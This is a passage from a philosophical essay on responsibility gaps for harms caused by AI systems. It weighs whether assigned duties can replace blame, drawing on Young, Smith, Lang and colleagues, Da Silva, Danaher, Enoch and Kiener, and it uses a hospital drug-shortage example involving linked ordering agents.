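Other critics doubt that Young needs a second model. Barry and Ferracioli argue that the liability model can apply to many contributors at once, so it need not exempt affluent shoppers. In their example, two people each light a fire, and the fires join and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. The law holds both people liable. Barry and Ferracioli also separate the *grounds* of liability, the reasons for holding someone liable, from its *object*, which is what the person is liable to. Someone can be liable to bear a burden without being liable to blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) similarly objects that Young has found a new ground for holding people responsible and has mistaken it for a new type of responsibility. These criticisms may well be right, but they don't undermine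 premise 2, since on either account a person can owe work or money towards a remedy without having been at fault.

### Fair shares of accountability

A review of Young's unfinished book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) points out that it has much in common with the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls divided responsibility between citizens as a body, who maintain fair background conditions, and citizens as individuals, who adjust their aims to what they can fairly expect. The same people have both roles, and the review suggests that Young helps to explain what each of them owes toward maintaining those conditions.

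The ethicist Patrick Taylor Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, applies Rawls's approach to weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In his example, a drone clearing a room for a team of soldiers classifies the person inside as a combatant in a split second and kills him. The commander could not have intervened, because the drone combines radar and other signals much faster than a person can follow. Smith thinks we should let institutions assign responsibility, and count a person as responsible when an institution has fairly assigned it to him, rather than begin by measuring each individual's moral contribution to such a death. He gives three arguments for starting with institutions.

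The *unfair burden* argument is that some moral demands require information no individual has or coordination no individual can achieve. It would be unreasonable to expect the commander to check every judgement the drone makes, or the ward manager to work out each night what three agents have arranged among themselves. The *agential influence* argument is that institutions shape what people can do and what they perceive. Soldiers who work with drones come to depend on them, much as people stopped memorising telephone numbers once their phones stored them. If we judge the soldier's choice but ignore whoever designed the equipment, we leave out much of what determined that choice. The *collective values* argument is that only institutions can provide certain goods. Civilians need assurance that soldiers will not abuse their power over them, and the good character of individual soldiers cannot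 provide it.

Smith then separates the ways we hold people accountable. Criminal liability, civil liability, damage to a career and public disapproval need not all fall on the same person. A manufacturer might compensate the victims while the commander loses a promotion. To find a fair distribution, he uses Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which means choosing rules without knowing which position one will occupy. Someone who knew she would be a senior executive might shield executives from accountability. If she might instead be a young lieutenant deciding whether to launch the drone, she would want the people who designed, tested and bought it to be accountable too. Smith recalls seeing simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and that indirectly influence what equipment the armed forces buy. The simulations contained no civilians, and the consultants took almost no responsibility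 for the tools that a lieutenant would later have to use lawfully.

Smith describes his view as a supplement to individual responsibility and "not a replacement" for it. It also differs from the proposal to assign duties in place of blame, because he keeps the usual consequences of blame, including punishment and disapproval. He distributes them on grounds of fairness and effectiveness instead of direct moral responsibility, which raises the worry that some people will suffer them without deserving to.

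The veil of ignorance can address part of that worry. Suppose I must choose rules for the hospital without knowing whether I will be the ward manager, the chief information officer, an employee of the supplier or the patient. I would probably want the hospital to compensate the patient whether or not anyone was at fault, since it can insure against the cost. I would also want the chief information officer to explain what happened. But I would not accept a rule under which I might lose my job over a transfer I had no power to stop. So the test seems to support spreading the costs widely while keeping punishment and censure for people who did something wrong. It gives this result only if the patient is among the positions I might occupy. Smith's examples are all positions inside the military system, which leaves out the civilians whom the weapon may kill.

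### Taking on responsibility voluntarily

A third defence comes from medicine. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his gives a high probability that it is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Nobody can explain the system's mistake, because its workings are opaque even to its programmers.

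Lang and colleagues find four gaps in this case and divide them between two groups. The clinicians and their hospital should take on the *explanatory* gap (telling patients how the system reached its result) and the *retrospective accountability* gap (answering for the harm afterwards). The programmers and their company should take on the *anticipatory* gap (foreseeing where errors will occur) and the *corrective* gap (keeping them from happening again). Lang and colleagues call this *responsibilization*, which means voluntarily accepting some responsibility for something one is not to blame for. The responsibility is shared so that no one person carries all of it.

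Lang and colleagues argue for assigning duties because everyone involved chose to work with a system they knew they could not see into. The choice may have been right, since a hospital that rejects the system still has human error and bias. But they foresaw the blame gaps and accepted them, and Lang and colleagues think it wrong to leave the whole burden to the patient. In the hospital case, the vendor's firm would look for other combinations of events that could empty a shelf, and the hospital would explain the shortage to the family and help them with its consequences.

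Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to replacing blame, because it is meant for the part of the harm for which no one deserves blame. Lang and colleagues still leave the radiologist with whatever ordinary responsibility he has outside the gaps. People also take on responsibilities that are not duties about the future. In their example, the radiologist tells the patient that it was his responsibility to ensure the patient's health and that he is sorry he failed, which is closer to accepting blame he does not deserve than to accepting a duty to monitor.

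### Whether anyone is fit to hold the duty

The proposals all give responsibility to people who were not at fault, as premise 2 allows. But Christian List, a philosopher who works on group agency, points out that needing someone to be responsible does not show that anyone is. The hospital's board could easily miss this. It might reason that somebody must be responsible for how the three agents behave together, that software cannot be, and that the ward manager is the person closest to the problem, and so conclude that she is responsible. Lang and colleagues have a similar doubt about the radiologist. They find it strange to give him all the responsibility for a joint decision "by process of elimination", merely because the other party was a machine.

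List's point is decisive where blame is concerned. Whether the ward manager deserves blame depends on what she did and what she knew, and the need for a culprit can't change either. Duties are different because assigning one is partly a decision. If a beach has no lifeguard, the danger to swimmers is a good reason to appoint one, although nobody at the beach has done anything wrong. But the danger does not make anyone there able to do the job, so the town has a reason to hire or train someone who can, or to close the beach if it can do neither.

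So premise 2 is true only of people who can do what the duty requires, or whom the organisation can enable to do it. For example, the hospital could enable the ward manager by giving them a say in transfers.

Lang and colleagues have a harder problem with the programmers. They identify gaps using the principle that "ought" implies "can". Clinicians ought to anticipate mistakes and prevent their recurrence, but it is unclear whether they still can once an opaque system is involved. The programmers cannot see inside the system either, so giving them the same duties does not help much. Lang and colleagues ask the company only to keep studying the system and use its errors to improve it, however gradually. A company can do this, but it cannot foresee which patient the system will fail, so it would inevitably breach a duty to do so.

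### What follows when someone neglects the duty

Whether premise 3 is true, that duties secure what we wanted from blame, depends on what blame is for. Even if it is true, the conclusion faces a difficulty that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised in her foreword to Young's book. If a person has a forward-looking responsibility to act and does nothing until the time for acting has passed, it is hard to see why she is not then guilty of having done nothing, since a duty is hardly a duty if neglecting it never earns blame.

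Barry and Ferracioli raise a similar objection by asking how Young would judge today's consumers and executives in twenty years if they had ignored her and millions of people had suffered as a result. If past neglect does not count under her model, people have little incentive to act now, because waiting will not increase what they owe later. Ignoring past neglect would also be unfair, because a country that wasted its money on weapons, and so cannot afford to improve its factories, could ask more prudent countries to pay a larger share. If past neglect does count, her model moves much closer to the liability model.

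A defender of Young might say that people who neglect a shared responsibility deserve criticism but not blame. This is plausible because it is often unclear what Young's model requires of any one person. Each of us takes part in many unjust processes and cannot work on all of them. Someone who ignores sweatshops because she spends her evenings campaigning for better housing has not obviously neglected anything. But duties attached to roles are meant to be definite. If the ward manager must compare the shelf with the patient list every evening, and one evening she does not bother, it is hard to criticize her without also blaming her. Rastogi reaches a similar conclusion about the kind of injustice Young discusses, using two fictional people in different positions in a sweatshop system to argue that political responsibilities may still lead to blame.

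In *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, Guljar (2026) defends Young against both objections but still wants the neglectful to face some consequences. He proposes *transformative sanctions*, punitive measures meant to disrupt an unjust structure, whether or not anyone deserves them. For example, a regulator might fine hospitals that have nobody watching how their agents interact. The fine would be hard to defend as a punishment if it fell equally on hospitals that had done everything they could. But fining only the hospitals that had neglected to appoint anyone would be very close to blaming them, because their neglect would be the reason for the fine.

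Van de Poel separates the five conditions for fair blame into two groups, which helps show how neglecting a duty leads back to blame. The first three, moral agency, causal connection and wrongdoing (he calls them *capacity*, *causality* and *wrongdoing*), determine whether someone owes an explanation. The other two, knowledge and freedom, determine whether the explanation is a good excuse.

Suppose that after the first shortage the hospital makes the evening comparison the ward manager's duty, and gives her the transfer list and the power to hold a transfer back. Some months later a drug again runs short on the day of a transfer. She goes home without making the comparison, and another patient is harmed. She is a capable adult, so she meets the capacity condition. If she had looked, she would have seen that the stock was too small and held the transfer back, so she also meets the causality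 condition. The wrongdoing is her failure to do something she owed to her patients. She is to blame if she merely wanted to leave early, but if she had spent the evening resuscitating someone, she would have an excuse, and questions about staffing would go to her superiors.

On the first occasion she also went home without making the comparison, and she did nothing wrong. The assignment of the duty has turned an innocent omission into a fault. Similar harms in future are therefore less likely to leave a blame gap, since there is now somebody who can be at fault for them. (If everyone does his or her duty and a patient is harmed anyway, nobody is, and the gap is as wide as before.)

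Even when somebody has breached a duty, the blame they deserve may not match the harm. Skipping one check on one evening is a fairly ordinary lapse that would usually have no consequences, but the patient's injury may be permanent. We can fairly blame the ward manager for what she neglected, but blaming her as heavily as the injury seems to call for would treat her bad luck as additional guilt. So a clear breach narrows the blame gap but may not close it.

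Duties can take the place of blame only in a limited sense, and "instead" in the conclusion and "replace" in the substitution claim have to be read that way. When nobody is to blame for a harm, somebody can still owe a duty to repair it. But assigning duties cannot replace the practice of blaming, because people who neglect their duties without excuse become blameworthy, though for neglecting a duty they already held rather than for the harm. Since Young, Smith, and Lang and colleagues all keep a place for ordinary blame, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one it began with: where nobody is to blame, we should assign duties, and we should keep blame for those who then neglect them.

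### Dropping the word "responsibility"

On another view, "responsibility" is the wrong word for this discussion. It has too many senses to be useful, and it suggests one person calling another to account, whereas many people usually contribute to harms that involve AI, and in different ways. If we ask who is responsible for what a machine did, as though the machine were a kind of agent, we may find no answer and conclude that there is a gap. We would do better to ask narrower questions, such as whether the officer had a duty to prevent the harm, whether the manufacturer must pay for the damage, and whether anyone failed to warn the users. Each of these has an answer given the details of a case, though the answer is sometimes no.

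Asking narrower questions is sound advice, but it does not remove the gap. In the hospital case, we can ask separately who had a duty to watch the three agents together and who deserves blame for the patient's injury, and the answer to both is nobody. The family may understand both answers and still think that something is missing. The substitution claim also does not depend on the disputed word "responsibility", since its premises are stated only in terms of blame, fault, harm and duties. Nussbaum's objection applies to those premises just as well without the word.

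## What blame does, and what a duty can do instead

Whether duties can achieve what we want from blame depends on what we want from it, and philosophers give several answers. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, collects most of them. Daniel Dennett thinks blame and punishment deter, because even roughly rational people keep to the rules when they expect to be blamed or punished for breaking them. Victoria McGeer thinks we also learn to notice moral reasons through other people's resentment and approval. For Miranda Fricker, blame is meant to make the wrongdoer feel remorse and see what he did as the victim sees it. Angela Smith treats blame as a protest against the idea that it was acceptable to treat the victim that way. Paulina Sliwa adds that a wrongdoer learns from blame what he now owes, such as an apology. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve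 to suffer, whether or not any good comes of it.

According to these answers, blame has at least eight functions. The table covers whether duties of care, monitoring and repair could serve each function if the hospital had assigned those duties in advance.

| Function | Can a duty perform it? | Why, in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning a wrong | Not at all | A duty sets out what someone must do and is not a judgement on what anyone did |
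| Satisfying justified anger | Not at all | Help may calm the family, but it gives their anger no proper target |
| Acknowledging the victim | Partly | The chief information officer can tell the family what happened and that it matters, but not that someone wronged them |
| Apology | Partly | He can say that the hospital is sorry, but he has no fault to confess |
| Compensation | Fully | The hospital can pay for the patient's care whether or not anyone was to blame |
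| Deterrence | Partly | The ward manager knows what to do each evening, but only a penalty for not doing it would deter her from neglect |
| Making a norm clear | Fully, once someone sees the need for the norm | A written duty to compare the shelf with the patient list is clearer than a reprimand |
| Learning | Fully, and often better than blame | Someone whose job is to find out why the shelf was empty can ask without accusing anybody |

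Some of these verdicts need qualifying. Neither money nor blame can undo a lasting injury, so a duty to compensate is no worse than blame in that respect. Deterrence is worth having mainly because it reduces harm, and a nightly check may reduce harm more than any threat would. In the hospital case, there was no carelessness for a threat to correct, since all four people were already doing what careful people in their posts would do. A threat might also have made the purchasing manager hoard drugs that other hospitals needed.

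The entry on norms holds only if somebody sees the need for a norm. McGeer argues that we discover new norms by blaming people and hearing their replies, because circumstances change faster than rules. Before the shortage, nobody thought that linked agents needed watching as a group. An angry family might prompt the board to see this, even if their anger at any particular member of staff is unfair.

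A duty cannot condemn anyone or satisfy anger, but these two outright failures are less damaging than they look. Where nobody did wrong, there is nothing to condemn, and anger at a particular person is not justified, however understandable it is. Blame could not properly do either of these things in the hospital case.

### When a gap should be filled

Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, uses the functions of responsibility to define a remedy. On his account, a person or body *fills* a gap by dealing with a harm for which they are not fully responsible on the leading theories. In doing so, they must perform some function that a theory of moral responsibility has to perform, and it must be proper for others to call on them to do it. He takes apportioning blame, compensation and apology as the main functions, but leaves open which are essential and why. Whoever fills a gap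 takes on only what is left after everyone else has received their due share.

This is different from naming someone to be responsible for whatever goes wrong. An organisation can do that in advance, for any outcome, and still leave all the functions of blame unperformed. Da Silva imagines a shipping company with a poorly paid middle manager who has few operational duties, but whose complicated job description makes him responsible for every crash. After a crash, the company can point to him, but the victims get no compensation and no explanation from anyone who knows what happened. Even a chief executive may be the wrong person for some functions, since one appointed after an oil spill may be unable to explain the decisions that led to it.

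Not every gap needs filling. In *Hurricane*, a storm does enormous damage for which humans bear little responsibility. People may want a culprit, but no agent is suitable, so Da Silva thinks there is no genuine gap. In *Beneficial Health Good*, an AI system detects lung cancer early without human supervision. It improves patients' lives and frees money and time for other care, but it sometimes reports cancer where there is none. Banning it to avoid gaps would leave far more people ill, and it is an open question whether anyone should have to answer for its mistakes. A no-fault compensation scheme would provide many of the benefits of holding someone answerable without placing the burden on one person.

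From such cases he derives six conditions, all of which must hold before someone should fill a gap.

1. The circumstances threaten more than trivial harm. A film-rental program that occasionally overcharges by a dollar does not qualify.
2. The gap is unavoidable, or there are good reasons to let it arise.
3. Somebody is able to address the harm.
4. Addressing it would serve a good that belongs to responsibility, such as redress. A bare desire for retribution is not enough, and neither is the hope of making people more careful.
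5. There are reasons to call on a specifiable person or body to do it.
6. There is no other morally acceptable way to secure the same good.

The hospital case easily meets the first condition. It meets the second because the agents were useful and the harm has already occurred. The other conditions have to be checked separately for each function. The hospital has the money to compensate, but if its insurer pays regardless of fault, the sixth condition fails and nobody needs to fill that gap. The insurer's payment can't replace an apology or an explanation, and it is reasonable to ask the chief information officer for both. Blame fails the fifth condition because no one is a fair target. So by Da Silva's own conditions, someone should apologise and explain, but the gap in blame stays open.

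Da Silva still has doubts about roles. A gap can remain when everyone has done their duty, and it can be unfair to assign the consequences to one role. In another of his cases, a government will allow a valuable diagnostic tool on the market only if one member of the development team accepts responsibility for all the harm it does, so many people benefit while one bears the risk. He also borrows a dilemma from Maximilian Kiener. Accepting a role cannot make blame appropriate if the holder is not at fault, and it adds nothing if she is, because she is then already blameworthy.

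Kiener's dilemma is convincing, but it concerns only blame. A ward manager who takes on the duty of repair does not agree in advance to be blamed. The fairness objection is also weaker if her duty is to see that the family gets help and the hospital pays for it. Da Silva does show that a hospital should not try to close a blame gap by writing unlimited responsibility into someone's contract.

### The retribution gap

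If duties cannot do what blame does, it matters how much people want blame. In 2016 John Danaher argued that they want it enough for its absence to be dangerous. As Kneer and Christen (2024) restate his argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, it starts from Matthias's responsibility gap for learning machines and adds that people are retributivists, who want to hold somebody responsible for a harm and punish them. The result is a *retribution gap*, in which people look for someone to punish but no one deserves punishment.

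Danaher's main worry is scapegoating. People who want a culprit may blame a programmer who took every precaution, and a manufacturer with something to hide may encourage them to blame the machine. If the wish to punish goes unsatisfied often enough, the public may also lose trust in the law. Because Danaher thinks retributivism is correct, he also worries that such gaps could give its opponents an opportunity to argue against it.

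Sven Nyholm thinks the search for a culprit need not fail. He regards an automated car as one partner in a collaboration that human beings direct, so he asks which of those people is most responsible. He thinks the answer depends on who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works.

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that the answers may point to different people. Suppose a man tells his car to take him to the grocery store, the manufacturer's software picks the route, and the car crashes. The driver chose the goal and the programmers chose the means, but they did not work together in a way that would make them jointly responsible. The answers to Nyholm's questions also point to different people when we ask them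 about the hospital's ordering agent. It follows the purchasing manager's preference for late orders, the chief information officer can disconnect it, the ward manager can see the shelf it is supposed to fill, and the vendor engineer understands it.

One could instead decide in advance that a commander or company answers for whatever their machines do. De Jong cites three drawbacks from Danaher. The rule may place more blame on the commander than people think is deserved, it may discourage the development of useful machines, and it is hard to apply where many loosely connected groups built the system. Strict liability can settle who pays, but it may still feel wrong to blame a programmer who could not have foreseen the accident. This fits the table, where a duty can fully secure compensation but cannot supply any condemnation.

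De Jong also worries that blaming everyone a little may not add up to the right total. The total could be wrong only if the size of the harm determined how much blame people must receive. If people deserve blame for what they did, the total is the sum of what each deserves, which is zero in the hospital case.

### A test in three countries

Kneer and Christen tested Danaher's claim about what people want. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Participants read a wartime story based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot was, at random, either an experienced human or an AI system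 that could make its own decisions. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were each causally and morally responsible.

The participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI pilot, and the general more responsible when he had sent the AI pilot. The table gives each difference as *Cohen's d*, which measures the gap between two averages relative to the spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

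| Country | Participants | Human pilot over AI pilot | General who sent AI over general who sent a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general and found no significant difference between the versions in any country. So the participants seem to have given the general some of the responsibility that they withheld from the machine. Sparrow had expected people to resist calling a machine morally responsible, but the AI pilot's average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from it in Japan.

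Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's hypothesis seems to be valid. Their study supports part of it, since participants still found somebody responsible when a machine did the killing. But none of the five questions was about punishment, or about whether participants would have minded if nobody were to blame. The story also describes a war crime, which gave participants a clear wrong to condemn, and some may have thought the general reckless for sending a machine at all. We can therefore learn little from it about the hospital case, in which everyone took reasonable care. Kneer and Christen also note that they used a single scenario and that all three countries are rich, educated, industrialised and democratic.

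### What people want and what they are owed

If better studies confirmed that people want a culprit even when nobody was careless, that still would not settle whether anyone owes them a culprit. Oimann and Tollon show in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the answer depends on an old dispute about which comes first, being responsible or holding responsible.

On a *response-independent* theory, someone is responsible because he had the required control and knowledge, and it is appropriate to hold him responsible only if he already is. Our reactions are at best a fairly good guide to whether he is. A survey of reactions therefore cannot make the ward manager blameworthy, just as a survey of jurors cannot make a defendant guilty. Steven Kraaijeveld goes further in his debunking argument against the retribution gap, claiming that our retributive intuitions are not even a good guide to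 who deserves blame.

On a *response-dependent* theory, which many philosophers trace to P.F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, responsibility depends on what Strawson called *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. To be responsible is to be someone towards whom these attitudes are appropriate, and there is no separate fact of responsibility for them to track. Surveys appear to matter more for this theory, and Oimann and Tollon think the evidence about robots is most awkward for it. If our reactions settle who is responsible, and people react to a bomber's software as responsible, it is hard to say why the software is not.

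The usual answer is that a reaction must also be *fitting*. If most people began to blame small children, that would not make the children blameworthy. But once a theory includes that requirement, the number of people who react with blame can't by itself settle whether someone is blameworthy. We still have to ask whether it is fitting to resent the chief information officer, who did what a careful person in his post would do.

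The family's wish for a culprit therefore doesn't show, on either view, that they are owed one. Da Silva usefully distinguishes a bare psychological desire from an intuition that survives reflection, and gives weight only to the intuition. Kneer and Christen measured first reactions. It would be more informative to tell participants exactly what everybody knew and did, and then ask them again.

A hospital can also use findings of this kind to see that somebody is likely to become a scapegoat, and that the family may regard a tidy list of new duties as an evasion. The findings may also help it find out what the family is missing. If people stop asking for a culprit once someone has fully explained what happened and paid for the patient's care, their demand for blame was partly a demand for things that a duty can provide.

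### Whether blame is worth keeping

Gogoshin thinks the whole debate overrates blame. On this view, blame's many functions serve two main aims, getting people to behave responsibly and getting them to repair the harm they do, and blame is a poor way to achieve either. It often teaches people to avoid blame rather than harm, like a driver who obeys the speed limit only to avoid a fine. It can also entrench injustice, because offenders from poor and troubled backgrounds often cannot make the amends others demand and are then blamed more for failing.

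As an alternative to blame, Gogoshin cites two examples from Bruce Waller, a philosopher who rejects moral responsibility altogether. By Waller's account, Toyota once fired assembly workers for their mistakes. The workers hid what mistakes they could and shifted the blame for the rest, and cars left the line with several defects each. Toyota later treated reporting a problem as a contribution and looked for the cause in the process instead of the worker. It became known for reliable cars. Air traffic control made a similar change, and its error rate fell sharply.

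The examples are good evidence that blame can hinder efforts to prevent harm, but weaker evidence that dropping it made the difference, since Toyota also started listening to its workers' advice. They also leave out the victim. A car factory mainly has to make sure the next car is sound, whereas the hospital also has to face a family whose relative has already suffered. Gogoshin recognises a need to repair and reconcile, and thinks responses other than blame can meet it. One, proposed by Derk Pereboom, is to replace resentment with sorrow and disappointment, which do not imply that anybody deserves to suffer.

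One reply draws on theories built on the reactive attitudes. If regarding someone as responsible simply consists in being prone to resentment or gratitude towards him, we could not replace blame with a more efficient tool and still treat one another as responsible people. If the ward manager skips her evening comparison because she wants to get home, and a patient who is harmed feels only sorrow about her conduct, he seems to overlook that she owed him the check. Disappointment comes closer, but we can be disappointed in someone who owed us nothing.

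I find that reply persuasive about the ward manager who skips her check, but it doesn't support blaming anyone in the original case. Strawson himself held that resentment is out of place when an injury results from ignorance or accident, because the injury then doesn't express ill will or indifference. So the theories that value blame most justify keeping it for people who neglect what they owe. They don't imply that the family loses anything it was entitled to when nobody has neglected a duty.

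### Blame and learning

Even deserved blame has a drawback. In *Varieties of responsibility*, a paper on what innovators owe to society, van de Poel and Sand point out that people who expect blame for defects in their products are less willing to look for them. So holding innovators responsible for the past can interfere with the forward-looking responsibility we also want them to take.

Fair blame depends partly on what a person knew, so blaming people more heavily for what they knew gives them more reason not to find out. Suppose the vendor engineer suspects that the ordering agent copes badly when a shortage and a transfer coincide. If she runs the test and confirms the problem, she can't plead ignorance if a patient is harmed before she fixes it, whereas she may still have an excuse if she never runs the test.

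If the engineer has a duty to search, she loses part of that excuse, because she would be at fault for not testing. But it is hard for others to tell whether she searched thoroughly, since she can run a hundred easy tests and truthfully report that the agent passed them all. The threat of blame can force her to test but can do little to make her curious about the result.

Assigned duties can therefore reproduce the problem they were meant to solve, because they create new faults for people to conceal. One response is to blame people for hiding or ignoring a problem, but not for finding it. This is roughly what safety engineers mean by a *just culture*. The ward manager could then say in the morning that she had missed the previous evening's comparison, and get help with her workload if that was the reason. If the hospital disciplines her for every missed comparison, its records will probably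 soon show that she made them all, whether or not she did.

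## Harm that follows although every duty was met

Patients can come to harm even if the hospital's records are honest and show that everyone did what their duties required. *Harm without breach* is harm that occurs although every duty holder met the required standard. A hospital that leaves thousands of decisions to software can expect some of it every year, whereas the storm that injures the passengers of a well-run transport company is a freak event.

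### What a careful reviewer lets through

Suppose the hospital's ordering agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which an average of 2 are harmful, meaning that they will leave a patient without a necessary drug unless somebody corrects them. The hospital gives a reviewer the duty to check a random 5 per cent of the decisions before they take effect. She recognises nine out of ten of the harmful decisions in her sample. Even a careful reviewer would miss the tenth, because it looks sound.

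The reviewer therefore has a chance of 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent, of catching any particular harmful decision. Out of 2 a month she catches 0.09 on average, and 1.91 pass. She has checked everything she had to check, as carefully as anyone could, so she has breached no duty. Larger samples give these averages:

| Share of decisions checked | Checks a month | Harmful decisions caught a month | Harmful decisions passed a month | Passed a year |
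|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.09 | 1.91 | about 23 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 | about 13 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1.8 | 0.2 | about 2 |

If the agent makes *N* decisions and a share *h* of them is harmful, there are *N* × *h* harmful decisions. If the reviewer checks a share *s* of all decisions and recognises a share *c* of the harmful ones she checks, then *N* × *h* × (1 − *s* × *c*) harmful decisions pass.

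The reviewer is faultless in all three rows, but the standard she had to meet differs. Checking 5 per cent would breach a rule that requires 50 per cent but satisfy one that requires 5. The standard of care therefore determines how much harm remains for which nobody is at fault, and a hospital could turn blameworthy harm into blameless harm simply by lowering the standard.

It is therefore natural to look at whoever chose the standard. Kiener, in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, points out that it may not be enough to know that autonomous cars "sometimes hit people". But a manager who had seen these figures when he chose the 5 per cent rule knew that about 23 patients a year would go without a drug, and that is specific enough for us to ask whether he chose well.

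Whether checking 5 per cent of decisions is enough depends on what checking costs and how serious the harm is. Suppose that each check takes two minutes and costs £1. Because the sample is random, the reviewer prevents about one harm for every 5,556 checks, however many she has already done. If it was worth £5,556 to spare the first patient a lasting injury, it is worth as much to spare the next one, until she has checked everything or her time would save more patients elsewhere in the hospital. So a 5 per cent rule would probably be careless if the injuries were serious, and the manager would be at fault. If the worst a bad decision could do was waste a box of tablets, 5 per cent might be enough.

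Random checking may also be the wrong method. Suppose that 1,000 of the decisions concern drugs that patients may need immediately, and that these include four-fifths of the harmful decisions. A reviewer who checks only those 1,000 catches 1.44 harmful decisions a month and lets 0.56 pass, about half as many as if she checked 5,000 at random. A hospital that knew this and kept sampling at random would have little excuse.

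Improvements of this kind reduce the remaining harm but do not eliminate it. Even if the hospital checks every decision, a patient goes without a drug about once every five months. By then, the managers and everyone else may have met their duties, leaving no one to blame. Several philosophers have proposed ways to cover such cases.

### Taking responsibility afterwards

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Onlookers would try to console the driver, but they would be taken aback if he said at once that he had nothing to reproach himself for. Williams called the feeling they expect of him *agent-regret*, a kind of regret that only the person who did the harm can feel.

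Enoch (2012), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, agrees that agent-regret is often appropriate but denies that it makes the driver responsible for the death. He distinguishes *being* responsible from *taking* responsibility. People are responsible for what is at the core of their agency, such as their own actions, whether or not they admit it. Other things are too remote from a person to take responsibility for, as Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves is for Enoch. The *penumbra* of agency lies between the two, and may include the acts of one's country, the acts of one's young children, and the consequences of one's own actions that one could not control. Nobody is automatically responsible for things in the penumbra, but a person can become responsible for them by an act of will, and sometimes has a moral duty to do so.

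Enoch's distinction explains why the driver would be wrong to shrug off the death even though it was not his fault, because he would be refusing something he ought to take on. It also fits some of the people in the hospital case, such as the chief information officer, who linked the agents but did not control the resulting shortage. It is less clear whether it fits the reviewer, who did not make the harmful decision and never saw it if it fell outside her sample. The decision may lie in her penumbra because reviewing the agent's decisions is her job, but by the same reasoning it might also lie in the penumbra of the person who hired her.

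In *Tort liability without taking responsibility*, the legal philosopher Maciej Juzaszek objects to this supposed duty by comparing it to a trap. An evil genius kidnaps John and tells him that he must choose A, but John loses a hundred dollars whether he does or not. Similarly, the lorry driver must either take on responsibility for something he could not control or become responsible for refusing. Parents and citizens have at least some choice about becoming parents or staying citizens, but nobody chose to be an agent whose actions have consequences. Juzaszek concludes that taking responsibility can be admirable but is not obligatory.

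The comparison is not quite fair, because John loses the same amount either way. The driver deserves criticism if he shrugs, but not if he does his duty by visiting the parents and telling them how sorry he is. It is also common for bad luck to give someone a duty. A person who happens to walk past a drowning child has a duty to help, though he did not choose to be there. Enoch himself replies that nearly all our duties depend on circumstances. Juzaszek still has a point against Enoch in particular, who elsewhere denies that luck in our circumstances can affect what we are responsible for. But the objection is weakest where people hold posts, because the chief information officer could have declined his job, much as the parents in Juzaszek's example could have decided not to have children.

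A bigger problem for the patient is that he may not be compensated. Juzaszek reads Enoch as allowing that the person who takes responsibility might only apologise and say that he is liable, without paying anything. If payment were the injurer's choice, a patient with large medical bills would have to rely on the injurer's conscience. The law could punish the injurer for refusing to pay, but that would not compensate the patient. If the law made him pay, it would be imposing liability on him whether or not he had taken responsibility.

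### Answering without fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the lorry driver already has a responsibility and doesn't need to create one. He holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this *strict moral answerability*, strict because it does not require fault. Every driver has to guard against hitting pedestrians. The lorry driver did so and hit one anyway, so he owes the parents an answer. He should tell them what happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. The answer can be as short as saying that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control.

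The argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on does not disappear. If I had good reason to take my children to the beach today and did not, I now have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver did everything his obligation required, but his precautions did not achieve their purpose. Kiener argues that the next best thing is for the driver to answer to the family, because dismissing the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would disrespect them and so harm them further. Kiener presents this account as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but says the argument is not conclusive.

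A simpler explanation is that people want to hear from the driver because they do not yet know whether he was careless. Van de Poel and Sand think we can appropriately demand an account from someone if we reasonably suspect that he had control over what happened. On that view, the demand would seem to lose its basis once an inquiry had cleared everybody. Kiener replies that a family who already know that the driver took care are still entitled to hear it from him. This is convincing for the driver, but it is less obvious that the family of the hospital's patient, after reading a full and honest report, could still insist on hearing from the engineer who tested the ordering agent two years earlier.

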